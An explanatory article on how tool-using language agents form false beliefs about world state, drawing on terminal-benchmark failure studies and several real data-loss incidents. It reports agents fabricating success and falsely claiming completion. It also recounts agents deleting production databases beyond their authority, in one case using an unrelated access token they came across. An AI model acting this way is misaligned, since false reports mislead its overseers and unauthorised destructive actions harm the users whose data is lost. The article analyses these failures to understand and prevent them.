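# How tool-using language agents lose track of world state and fail to recover

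## Agents, world state and belief

A language agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a goal by acting on its environment, for example by running shell commands, clicking through web pages, querying a database or editing files. Each action can change the conditions for later ones, but the model can't observe those conditions directly. It has to infer from the text its tools return which files now exist, which orders went through and which server is running. If it infers wrongly, its next steps can each be reasonable given what it believes and still do damage. Agents also often fail to correct such an error when a later tool reply contradicts it. Researchers in robotics and planning faced the same problem decades before language models, and most of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

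### The agent loop

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two interact in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. A run's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and replies,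 in order.

Codex keeps its requests stateless, so every call to the model resends the entire conversation. At step 50, the model therefore has only its training and the current prompt to work from. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call can use, limits the prompt's length. When the conversation passes a threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list meant to represent them. If compaction drops a detail, the model can no longer use it unless the agent fetches it again.

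The final message ends the loop. In it, the agent may say that it has added a file, but the basic loop does not check the disk to confirm this.

### World state, observation and belief state

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call as an operation that takes a tool, its arguments and the current state of the environment, and produces feedback and a new state. The feedback is added to the agent's history, but the new state stays in the environment, on a disk or a remote server.

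The world state consists of the facts about files, services, accounts or objects that determine what an action will do. An observation is what a tool or sensor returns, and it usually covers only part of the world state. The belief state is the agent's estimate of the world state. "Belief" here is a technical term that does not imply a mind. In this sense, a thermostat with a faulty sensor has a wrong belief state.

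Planning researchers describe an action by its preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and its postconditions, which should be true afterwards. Creating a directory called `results` requires that the parent directory exists, that the account has permission to write there, and that the name is free. The postcondition is that `results` exists. If the agent's next command moves a file into `results`, the postcondition of the first command is a precondition of the second. An agent that assumes `results` exists without checking is relying on its belief state, although whether the move works depends on the world state.

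An agent's belief can differ widely from the world state by the end of a failed run. In 58.3% of failed runs on *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, the agent declared the task complete but the final state failed verification. In the other 41.7%, the agent used up its interaction budget. False completions made up 75.0% of GPT-5.5's failed runs. These declarations are imperfect evidence of what an agent "believed", since a model can also announce success without grounds, but they record what the agent reported about the world at a moment when a checker could inspect it.

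### The Bayes update

The standard theory of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it means to move, overshoots a turn, or mistakes a corridor for a corner. A POMDP describes such a problem with a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and a reward for each action in each state. It also specifies the probability of each next state after an action and the probability of each observation in the new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

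Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language agents in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. In their smart-home example, a command to turn off the lights works with 90% probability, and with 10% probability a network delay or system error leaves everything as it was.

Kaelbling and her co-authors split the agent in two. A state estimator maintains the belief state, and a policy chooses actions on the strength of it. They consider letting the belief state be simply the most probable state of the world, and reject this because an agent also needs to register how unsure it is. A lost robot should perhaps read a sign before it moves. Their belief state is therefore a probability distribution over all possible states, and the estimator revises it after every action by Bayes' rule:

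b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here *b* is the belief state before the action, and *b*(*s*) is the probability it assigns to the world being in state *s*. The action is *a*, the observation that follows it is *o*, and *s*′ is a state the world might be in afterwards. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′, and Σₛ sums over every possible starting state *s*. *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability of observing *o* if the action led to *s*′. The result, *b*′(*s*′), is the new belief in *s*′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the estimator divides the right-hand side for each *s*′ by the total over all *s*′ to make the new beliefs add up to 1.

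The sum is a prediction made from the action alone, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the observation. Both are necessary, but the prediction is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action changes the state.

This example uses invented but plausible figures for the command that creates a directory. The directory is certainly absent at the start, and the command succeeds 95% of the time. It prints nothing when it succeeds. When it fails, it prints an error half the time and nothing the other half. A failure that prints nothing is a silent failure, which is an action that fails without returning a recognizable error.

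Prediction gives a probability of 0.95 that the directory is present and 0.05 that it is absent. The agent then observes silence, which has probability 1 if the directory is present and 0.5 if it is absent. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "present" and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for "absent". Dividing 0.95 by the total, 0.975, shows that the silence raises the agent's belief in success only from 95% to about 97.4%.

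Listing the parent directory takes one quick command and is a much better observation, because the result differs sharply between the two states. Suppose a listing is right 999 times in 1,000. If `results` appears in it, belief in success rises to about 99.997%. If `results` is missing, belief falls to under 4%.

POMDP theory does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both, and the best policy weighs the two together. Whether a check is worth running therefore depends on what the next command would do if the agent's belief were wrong. A remaining doubt of 2.6% hardly matters if that command will stop with a clear error when the directory is missing, but it matters a good deal if the command could overwrite something.

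Some harnesses replace empty output with a message. In *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024), when a command produces no output, the model is told that it "ran successfully and did not produce any output." This message is helpful when empty output reliably means success, and it avoids confusing the model with a blank response. With the figures above, it would be false about one time in 39, and it would give the model less reason to check whether the command worked.

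### Beliefs held in a transcript

A language agent usually has no state estimator. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ReAct design, in which the harness appends every action and observation to a history, and the model infers the present state from it whenever it chooses an action. The agent's beliefs are implicit in the transcript and in the model's reading of it. One reason for this design is that, as *PABU* (2026) notes, neither the dynamics of the environment nor the ideal way of condensing a history into a belief is known in practice. For example, the failure probabilities of an office file server are unknown.

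The design has drawbacks. In a POMDP, a correctly computed belief state is all the agent needs from its past to make decisions. A transcript lacks this property. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can justify the same belief but differ in order, length or wording, and the model may then act differently on them. The model must also reconstruct the belief from raw text at every call. Their remedy is a separate module that computes the Bayes update and gives the model only the resulting probabilities. This improved results in a standard toy problem and a simulated network attack, but the module needs the two probability tables in advance, so it works only in environments that someone has already modelled.

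Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent-BRACE* that a free-form summary reduces a distribution to a single best guess. In the directory example, "97.4% likely to exist" becomes "created `results`", and every later prompt omits the doubt. Their system instead stores separate claims, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". With a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, it solved 72.8% of tasks in text-based games, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained to act directly on the history.

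The model may still hold an estimate internally. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments with 40 hidden Markov models, which are processes that emit symbols according to a state no observer sees. Simple linear probes could recover the correct belief state from the internal activations of ordinary language models. However, the measurements came after at least 15,000 tokens of output from a single process, and a shell session offers nowhere near that much regular evidence about whether one directory exists. A harness also cannot consult such an internal estimate the way it could consult an explicit one.

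### Four kinds of state error

An agent's picture of the world can be wrong because the agent never gathered the evidence, lost it from context, misread it, or read it but did not act on it. These causes need different repairs, so it helps to know which occurred in a given run.

An agent that runs a command to create `results`, sees no output and carries on has not checked that `results` exists, even though one more command would have revealed a failure. Unverified assumptions like this were the most common root cause in the failed terminal runs annotated in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

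Agents can also lose evidence that was once in their context. *Meta-Task* (2026) attributes 47.3% of 146 failed terminal runs to compaction, which had summarized away earlier observations, including constraints that the task depended on. This diagnosis was made after the fact, but *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) provides experimental support. Restoring a missing result to the prompt raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length had no effect.

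An agent misreads evidence when it has the evidence but interprets it wrongly. For example, it might list the wrong folder, get an empty result and conclude that its files are gone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes misreading from failing to retrieve evidence and from ignoring a tool's result. Misreading seems to cause less trouble than one might expect. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, only 10 first went wrong at the stage where an agent interprets a result and updates its records.

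In the same study, 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures come from a language model's annotations of multi-agent runs, where one agent may hold evidence that another never sees, so they do not transfer directly to a single agent at a terminal. One trajectory in the study does involve a single agent, which had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two observations had shown evidence of the mistake.

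Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, such as a knife in plain view on the table. They asked the model yes-or-no questions at three points and compared the answers it favoured with the truth. Before the action, it favoured neither answer. After the action but before the environment's reply, it strongly favoured a wrong answer. The reply shifted it slightly towards the right answer, but it still favoured the wrong one. In terms of the Bayes update, the model made a prediction and then gave the correction too little weight. Adding a plain description of the true state to the history raised the success rate.

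*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can encode the state of the world correctly and still choose the wrong move. The agents moved through a small grid, seeing only adjacent cells, and many went back and forth between the same squares. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered the map observed so far with very high accuracy, and could also identify the better move. Yet in 34% to 58% of the grid positions tested, depending on the model, the probe was right and the agent's chosen move was wrong. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%. Probes can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and these were open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the strongest current ones. Still, the result distinguishes two failures that look identical in a transcript. Restating the facts may help an agent that has not updated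 its belief, as it did for the household agents. If the model already encodes the facts but still chooses badly, restating them will probably help less, and a more promising approach is a check outside the model that compares what the agent expected with what it observed, which roboticists call execution monitoring.

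## How terminal agents went wrong in 1,184 failed runs

In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history git records. The agent started in the folder `/app`. At step 2 it ran a command that searched for the repository and changed into whatever folder the search returned. The command printed nothing. The agent took this to mean that it was now inside the repository, but it was still in `/app`.

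The likely cause is the way `dirname` handles empty input. If the search finds no repository, `dirname` returns a dot, which stands for the current directory, and changing into the current directory always works. The shell would then have returned a success code even though the postcondition was false, and a harness that checked only exit codes would have missed the failure.

At step 6 the agent ran git commands to show the current branch and create a branch called `main`. Again it saw no output. Git normally prints a confirmation when it creates a branch and an error when it runs outside a repository, so the empty output matched neither case. The agent could easily have investigated this discrepancy by printing the current directory, but it started on the site instead. Zhao and colleagues mark this step as the lock-in, after which they observed no correct recovery. For the next 16 steps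 the agent wrote pages in `/app` without an error. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished site for a commit, and the command failed with a "not a git repository" error.

An agent can go just as wrong when it has seen the error message. In another run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. It began its first command with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The error means only that the container doesn't have `sudo`, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

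Its next command tried to create the directory without `sudo` and then add a user group with `sudo`. The agent joined the two parts with `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds, so another `sudo` error implied that the directory now existed. The agent took the error as another refusal. It tried the same thing under `/tmp`, decided that it could not write there either, and finally created the directory in its own home folder, where it applied the access rules and checked them. It had applied the rules correctly, but to the wrong directory. The check also listed the owner as root, the administrator account, so the agent had almost certainly been running with full rights from the start.

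### Collecting and labelling the runs

Both runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line. Each task runs in its own container, and a test suite checks only the final state. Zhao and colleagues combined seven models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B) with three harnesses. MiniSWE has a lightweight, SWE-agent-style interface, OpenHands is a larger platform with many tools, and Terminus2 drives a terminal session directly.

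From a pool of 240 tasks, the study kept 89 on which all 21 combinations of model and harness could be compared. This left 1,794 usable runs with more than 63,000 steps, of which 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini under MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 under OpenHands. The harness could make a large difference, since Gemini passed 40% under Terminus2.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed the whole run and checked the draft, discussed the cases where they differed, and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for root causes and a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the timing of errors. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Some of this agreement may come from both people having worked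 from the model's draft.

The study also leaves out 1,197 of the 5,040 possible runs on the full pool, which ended abnormally or never finished. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that dropping timeouts may introduce bias. The missing runs would include agents that looped until their time ran out, so the data may understate how often agents get stuck.

### From decisive error to visible sign

For each failed run, the annotators recorded three steps. The decisive error is the one that, judged in hindsight from the whole run, determined the failure, and it may not be the first error. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The third is the step where the first observable sign of a problem appears, if there is one. In the website run, these are steps 2, 6 and 23.

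Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into failure by about step 12. Among runs with an observable sign of failure, the median first sign appeared around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way in.

Agents had a median of only one step in which to recover. The medians of 7 and 12 differ by five steps because a minority of runs stayed recoverable for much longer. In 39% of failed runs, agents had no steps in which to recover, while 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

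A harness that intervenes only after an error message will therefore often be too late, and even a separate model that read partial runs rarely flagged a problem before lock-in. An agent can check the assumption itself without waiting for an error, and in the website run it could have discovered its mistake this way at step 3.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sort the decisive errors into three groups. An error is epistemic if the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information that would have prevented it. Available information includes facts the agent could have fetched with one more command. A competence error occurs when the agent lacks the knowledge or skill for the task, and an environment error occurs when something outside the agent blocks it.

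| Group | Type of decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignoring evidence against an assumption | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the domain or tool | 24.0% |
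| | Sound strategy, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Epistemic errors account for 57.9% of failures, but this overstates the share caused by errors about world state. An agent that forgets a stated requirement may still have an accurate picture of the disk. Without forgotten requirements, epistemic errors account for about 43% of failures, and some of those involve false premises about the task rather than the environment. Errors about world state are still probably the largest single source of failure in these runs.

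The types also overlap. Zhao and colleagues present the `sudo` run as a false premise, although it began with a misread error message, which has its own category. Misreading looks rare in this table, as it did in the multi-agent failures described earlier, perhaps partly because annotators file a misreading under the belief it produced. The distinction matters because a rule that agents must verify their assumptions would help in the website run, where the agent had no evidence either way. It might not help the Gemini agent, which thought it had evidence and so might have seen no assumption to verify.

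Epistemic errors made up the largest share of failures for every combination of model and harness, from 44% for Qwen under OpenHands to 80% for Claude under Terminus2. A high share doesn't imply a high failure rate, since Claude under Terminus2 passed 40% of its tasks, compared with 34% overall. It may simply mean that an agent rarely fails for lack of knowledge.

### What agents did after lock-in

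The annotators also classified what each agent mainly did between lock-in and the end of the run. "Wasted steps" below are all the steps agents took in that period.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
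| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Fabricated success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

By the definition of lock-in, none of these runs recovered. Repairing the wrong problem took the most time. Agents that did this had detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, and they tried one plausible repair after another without revisiting the diagnosis. In planning terms, they kept replanning from a false belief state. Telling such an agent that it has made an error adds little, because it has already detected that something is wrong.

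The table understates fabrication because it counts only each run's main behaviour. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed results or completion on fake evidence. In 84% of those runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median onset was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to a failure already under way, not its cause. The timing is consistent with this, but the annotators placed lock-in after seeing the whole run. Because an agent that starts inventing results has stopped recovering, the fabrication may have influenced where they placed it. Either way, a report of success late in a run is weak evidence about the world state.

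### Errors in successful runs

In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. The other 29% had no observable errors. Recovery took a median of 5 steps in successful runs, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, met shell and interface errors at comparable rates in successful and failed attempts at business-software tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' data, however, the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, against 37% of failed runs.

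Agents might succeed more often if they paid attention to errors, but this gap is an association and could have several other causes. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any point counts. A failed run typically locked in at about step 12 and showed its first visible sign at about step 16, so many of the failed agents may have had nothing to respond to in time. The annotators also knew how each run had ended, and may have been more likely to count a half-hearted retry as a response if the task later passed.

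Task difficulty is a further problem, since easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to understand and fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows that difficulty can distort results, using 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. Earlier studies had reported the opposite, largely because hard tasks take longer.

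In their analysis, agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation did succeed more consistently. This independently supports the idea that checking helps, although better models may check more. Zhao and colleagues gave every task to the same 21 systems, so their data would allow a similar comparison, within each task, of how agents respond to error signals.

### Testing the labels by restarting agents

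Everything about timing in this study rests on people reading a finished run and deciding where it went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels of this kind by experiment. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent that used the open model Qwen3.6-27B. For many points in each run, they reconstructed the exact state of the environment and let the agent continue from there several times with fresh randomness. A run needed 331 of these continuations on average. The proportion that succeed from a given step estimates the agent's remaining chance of success:

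*V*(*h*ₜ) = *P*(success | *h*ₜ, remaining budget)

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, and *V* is the chance of success if the same agent continues from that history. In a failed run, *V* starts at the agent's usual pass rate on the task and ends at zero. If a single step caused the failure, *V* should fall sharply at that step.

Four language models had marked the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the chance of success did not drop. A human annotator's labels were not clearly better. Shen and colleagues tested ten of them and found no drop at five. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss or more. For those runs, there may be no good way to say which error was decisive.

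Agreement was also much lower than among Zhao and colleagues' annotators. The human and a Claude model separately labelled the same 30 failed runs and gave the same answer in 15. The rubrics differ, and a weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, but the contrast makes it more plausible that a model's draft helped Zhao and colleagues' annotators agree.

The restart experiments support the finding that failure starts early. The largest loss came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of 47 cases it came at or before the agent's first edit. It usually happened at an unremarkable step, such as reading a file, when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis.

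The one-step recovery window is more doubtful. Shen and colleagues also located a point of no return, from which they were statistically confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the step with the largest loss. Their agents and tasks were different, so six steps can't simply replace one, but hindsight could well make the window look too short. An annotator sees only one continuation from each step, and if the agent doesn't recover in that one, the annotator can't know whether it would have recovered in three of the next ten. Even at step 23 of the website run, nothing obvious prevented the agent from finding the repository and moving the finished pages into it. The run locked in because the agent didn't do this, but it might have in another attempt from the same step.

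In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) obtained a result more favourable to hindsight labels. They call a step a decisive error if replacing it with a better one, with everything before it unchanged, would have led to success. They labelled the earliest such step in 102 failed coding runs. For a random sample of 30 runs, they corrected that step without consulting the reference solution and resumed the agent from there. All 30 runs then succeeded.

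This is consistent with the restart experiments, because a correction gives the agent a sound diagnosis or a working edit, whereas a restart gives it nothing new. The same correction might also have rescued the run at several other steps, and Wang, Xie and Huo say their test does not prove that the labelled step was the only cause. They also kept only runs that failed exactly one test, many of which were probably close to passing. Hindsight labels seem fairly good for finding where a correction would help but poor for finding when the agent lost its chance to recover.

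### Other domains and newer models

The pattern also appears outside these terminal tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled increments. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 variants on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the number of subtasks grew, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped steeply at a point that depended on the domain.

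In one of their examples, which resembles the website run, a command fails silently, the agent treats it as successful, and later commands build on a change that never happened. HORIZON classifies this as "history error accumulation" and has a separate category for "false assumption". Planning errors and lost or neglected memory are the most prominent causes in their results, whereas Zhao and colleagues rank false premises first. Because the two schemes divide up similar events differently, this contrast is weak evidence that the underlying causes differ. HORIZON's labels are also less reliable. A language model assigned them, and they were checked against human judgement on only 40 runs, where two experts agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.61).

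*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four other benchmarks, which include customer service and household tasks. It distinguishes failures in planning and acting, in monitoring, and in evaluating the outcome, and found that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Terminal agents that ignored error signals would fit the monitoring group, and those that claimed false success would fit the evaluation group. But the recurrence of these kinds of failure doesn't suggest that the 30.7% figure for false premises would carry over to another setting.

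That figure also may not hold for current models. The seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025, and their best combination passed 45% of its tasks. As of October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 87.6% using the Terminus 2 harness. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* is 91.4%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Version 2.1 also has 89 tasks, but they are a different selection. The scores are therefore only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, but the improvement is still very large.

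The Terminal-Bench team responded with harder tasks. When version 3.0 came out, the best models passed about 34% of them. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%, so the leading agents still fail about a third of the tasks. The scores record only outcomes, so they can't show whether the remaining failures have the same causes as the earlier ones. Newer models may have reduced failures from knowledge gaps more than failures from false premises, which would make the epistemic share larger, but this is a guess.

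Some agents still struggle to recover from errors even after being trained to do so. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a method for training agents to recover and tests it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A language model judged the outcomes, and people checked them. The trained agent recovered more often than the untrained one in every error category, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for errors in planning, implementation, verification and the management of time and other resources. The rate exceeded 32% only for mistakes in using terminal commands. An invalid command usually produces an immediate error message, whereas a wrong plan can run for many steps without one.

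## Files and databases deleted on a false belief

Agents have destroyed real data on people's own computers and servers through mistakes similar to those seen in Terminal-Bench. In the benchmark, an agent that misjudges the file system fails a test, and the damage stays in its container. The real incidents are much less well documented than annotated benchmark runs. The evidence is usually the user's account, a few commands and an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

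### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on Windows. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files into a folder named `anuraag_xyz project`. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) describes what happened next, based on Gupta's post-mortem. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. According to Gupta, the `mkdir` command it ran to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which was meant to move every file in the current folder into the new folder, one level up.

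Gupta attributes the loss to how `move` handles its destination. The command puts a file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file if nothing with that name exists. On his account, Windows renamed every file in turn to `anuraag_xyz project`, each one overwriting the last, until only one file was left.

The first half of this story is plausible, but the second half is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and that AI had helped with the analysis. Several programmers disputed his analysis in the Hacker News thread he opened. One pointed out that `move` refuses to send several files to a destination that isn't a folder, and gives the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another maintained that Windows creates the missing folder instead. These accounts conflict, but neither would result in overwriting.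 A third commenter checked the session's output and noted that overwriting should have left one file named `anuraag_xyz project` in the parent folder, but no such file appeared there.

Overwriting would be easier to explain if the agent had moved the files one at a time, because `move` renames a single file when the destination is missing. Even then, Windows normally asks before replacing an existing file, except when the command runs from a batch file. An aborted `move` would have left the files in the original folder, but that folder ended up empty. Some commenters suspected that Gemini CLI's restrictions on working outside the project folder had interfered with the commands, but nobody demonstrated this. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats the overwriting account and links to Gupta's bug report and a purported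 transcript, so it adds no independent confirmation. Gupta's files disappeared after the agent moved them to a folder it had not checked, but it is still unknown how.

Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have shown whether the new folder existed, but the agent may have had trouble doing this. It later wrote that its security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory, although its shell commands had targeted that area. If this is accurate, the agent could attempt changes in a place that at least some of its tools could not inspect. It could still have tried listing the parent folder through the shell before moving anything.

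Gupta said he recovered nothing. When he couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the change, and it searched without success. It then output a message stating that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the agent had lost his data. News reports treated this message as a confession, but the agent had observed nothing new about the `mkdir` command. The message was another estimate of the world state, based on the same transcript as the earlier one, and could be wrong in the same way.

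Commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about whether such explanations are useful. One argued that a model asked for its reasons gives whatever answer a person might plausibly give, and will just as readily explain actions in a made-up transcript. Another replied that the model can reread its whole context, including tool output that some interfaces hide from the user, and so may spot what went wrong faster than a person can. Both points are sound. An agent's explanation can help an investigator find a useful line in the log, but it isn't a record of what caused the action.

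### Belief and authority

Gupta had asked the agent to move his files, so it had the authority to do what it thought it was doing. Its mistake was about the world state. It believed that the folder existed, and Gupta would have had no complaint if it had.

Other deletions are wrong even if the agent knows exactly what it is deleting, because it lacks the authority to delete it. Also in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*). The freeze ruled out the deletion whether or not the agent had an accurate picture of the database. The owner, Jason Lemkin, eventually got his data back, according to WinBuzzer.

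An agent's authority comes from what its user has asked for or allowed. Its access depends on its credentials and on any sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and services its commands can reach. An agent has excess permission when its access exceeds its authority. A useful test for any incident is whether the user would have approved of the action if the agent's belief had been true. Gupta would have, but Lemkin would not, since a freeze covers deliberate deletions too. Some incidents, including the best documented case of 2026, involve both a false belief and excess permission.

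### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one holding its customers' data. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the hosting company, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two companies had reasons to blame each other, so the facts they agree on are fairly secure.

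The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway carried it out at once, and Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

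When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect nothing outside staging. That explanation is the only evidence of the false belief, and it is ambiguous. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or thought that staging and production had separate volumes when they shared one. Looking up which environments used that volume ID would have exposed either mistake.

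Railway's API documentation also warned that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent, according to an employee in Railway's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), which concerns a different customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. The 48-hour period for undoing a deletion applied only to Railway's web dashboard. The warning wouldn't have told the agent which database it was about to delete, but it did make clear that a wrong guess would delete data permanently.

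The agent also lacked the authority to delete the volume, even if it had belonged only to staging. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could delete anything, and that every Railway token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab disputes the second claim, since Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace or project, but he concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. This token covered Crane's whole account. A token limited to domains would have blocked the request despite the agent's false belief, and the agent probably wouldn't have made the request if its belief about the volume had been correct.

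Crane at first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. He restored that copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept backups elsewhere, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Railway later recovered the full database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reported. Railway then extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the API.

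### A production database in place of a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, a developer's agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, emptied the live database of a personal project hosted on Supabase while repairing the database's schema, the definition of its tables. AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Claude Opus 5 Coding Agent Reportedly Reset a Live Supabase Production Database* identifies the command as `prisma migrate diff`, part of Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure.

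With the right arguments, the command is the harmless comparison its name suggests. To plan a change, the classic version of Prisma replayed the project's whole history of changes in a second database, called the shadow database, to work out what the real one should look like. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that the tool usually creates and deletes this database itself. Hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user has to supply one. Here the agent supplied the address of the production database, and Prisma treated it as disposable and dropped all 22 tables.

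The agent may have believed that the address led to an empty test database, which would be a false belief about the world state. Or it may have known that the address was the production one but not that Prisma erases whatever database it gets for this purpose, which Zhao and colleagues would class as missing knowledge of a tool. Listing the tables at the address would have corrected the first mistake, because a database with 22 tables in use is clearly not disposable, but it would not have corrected the second.

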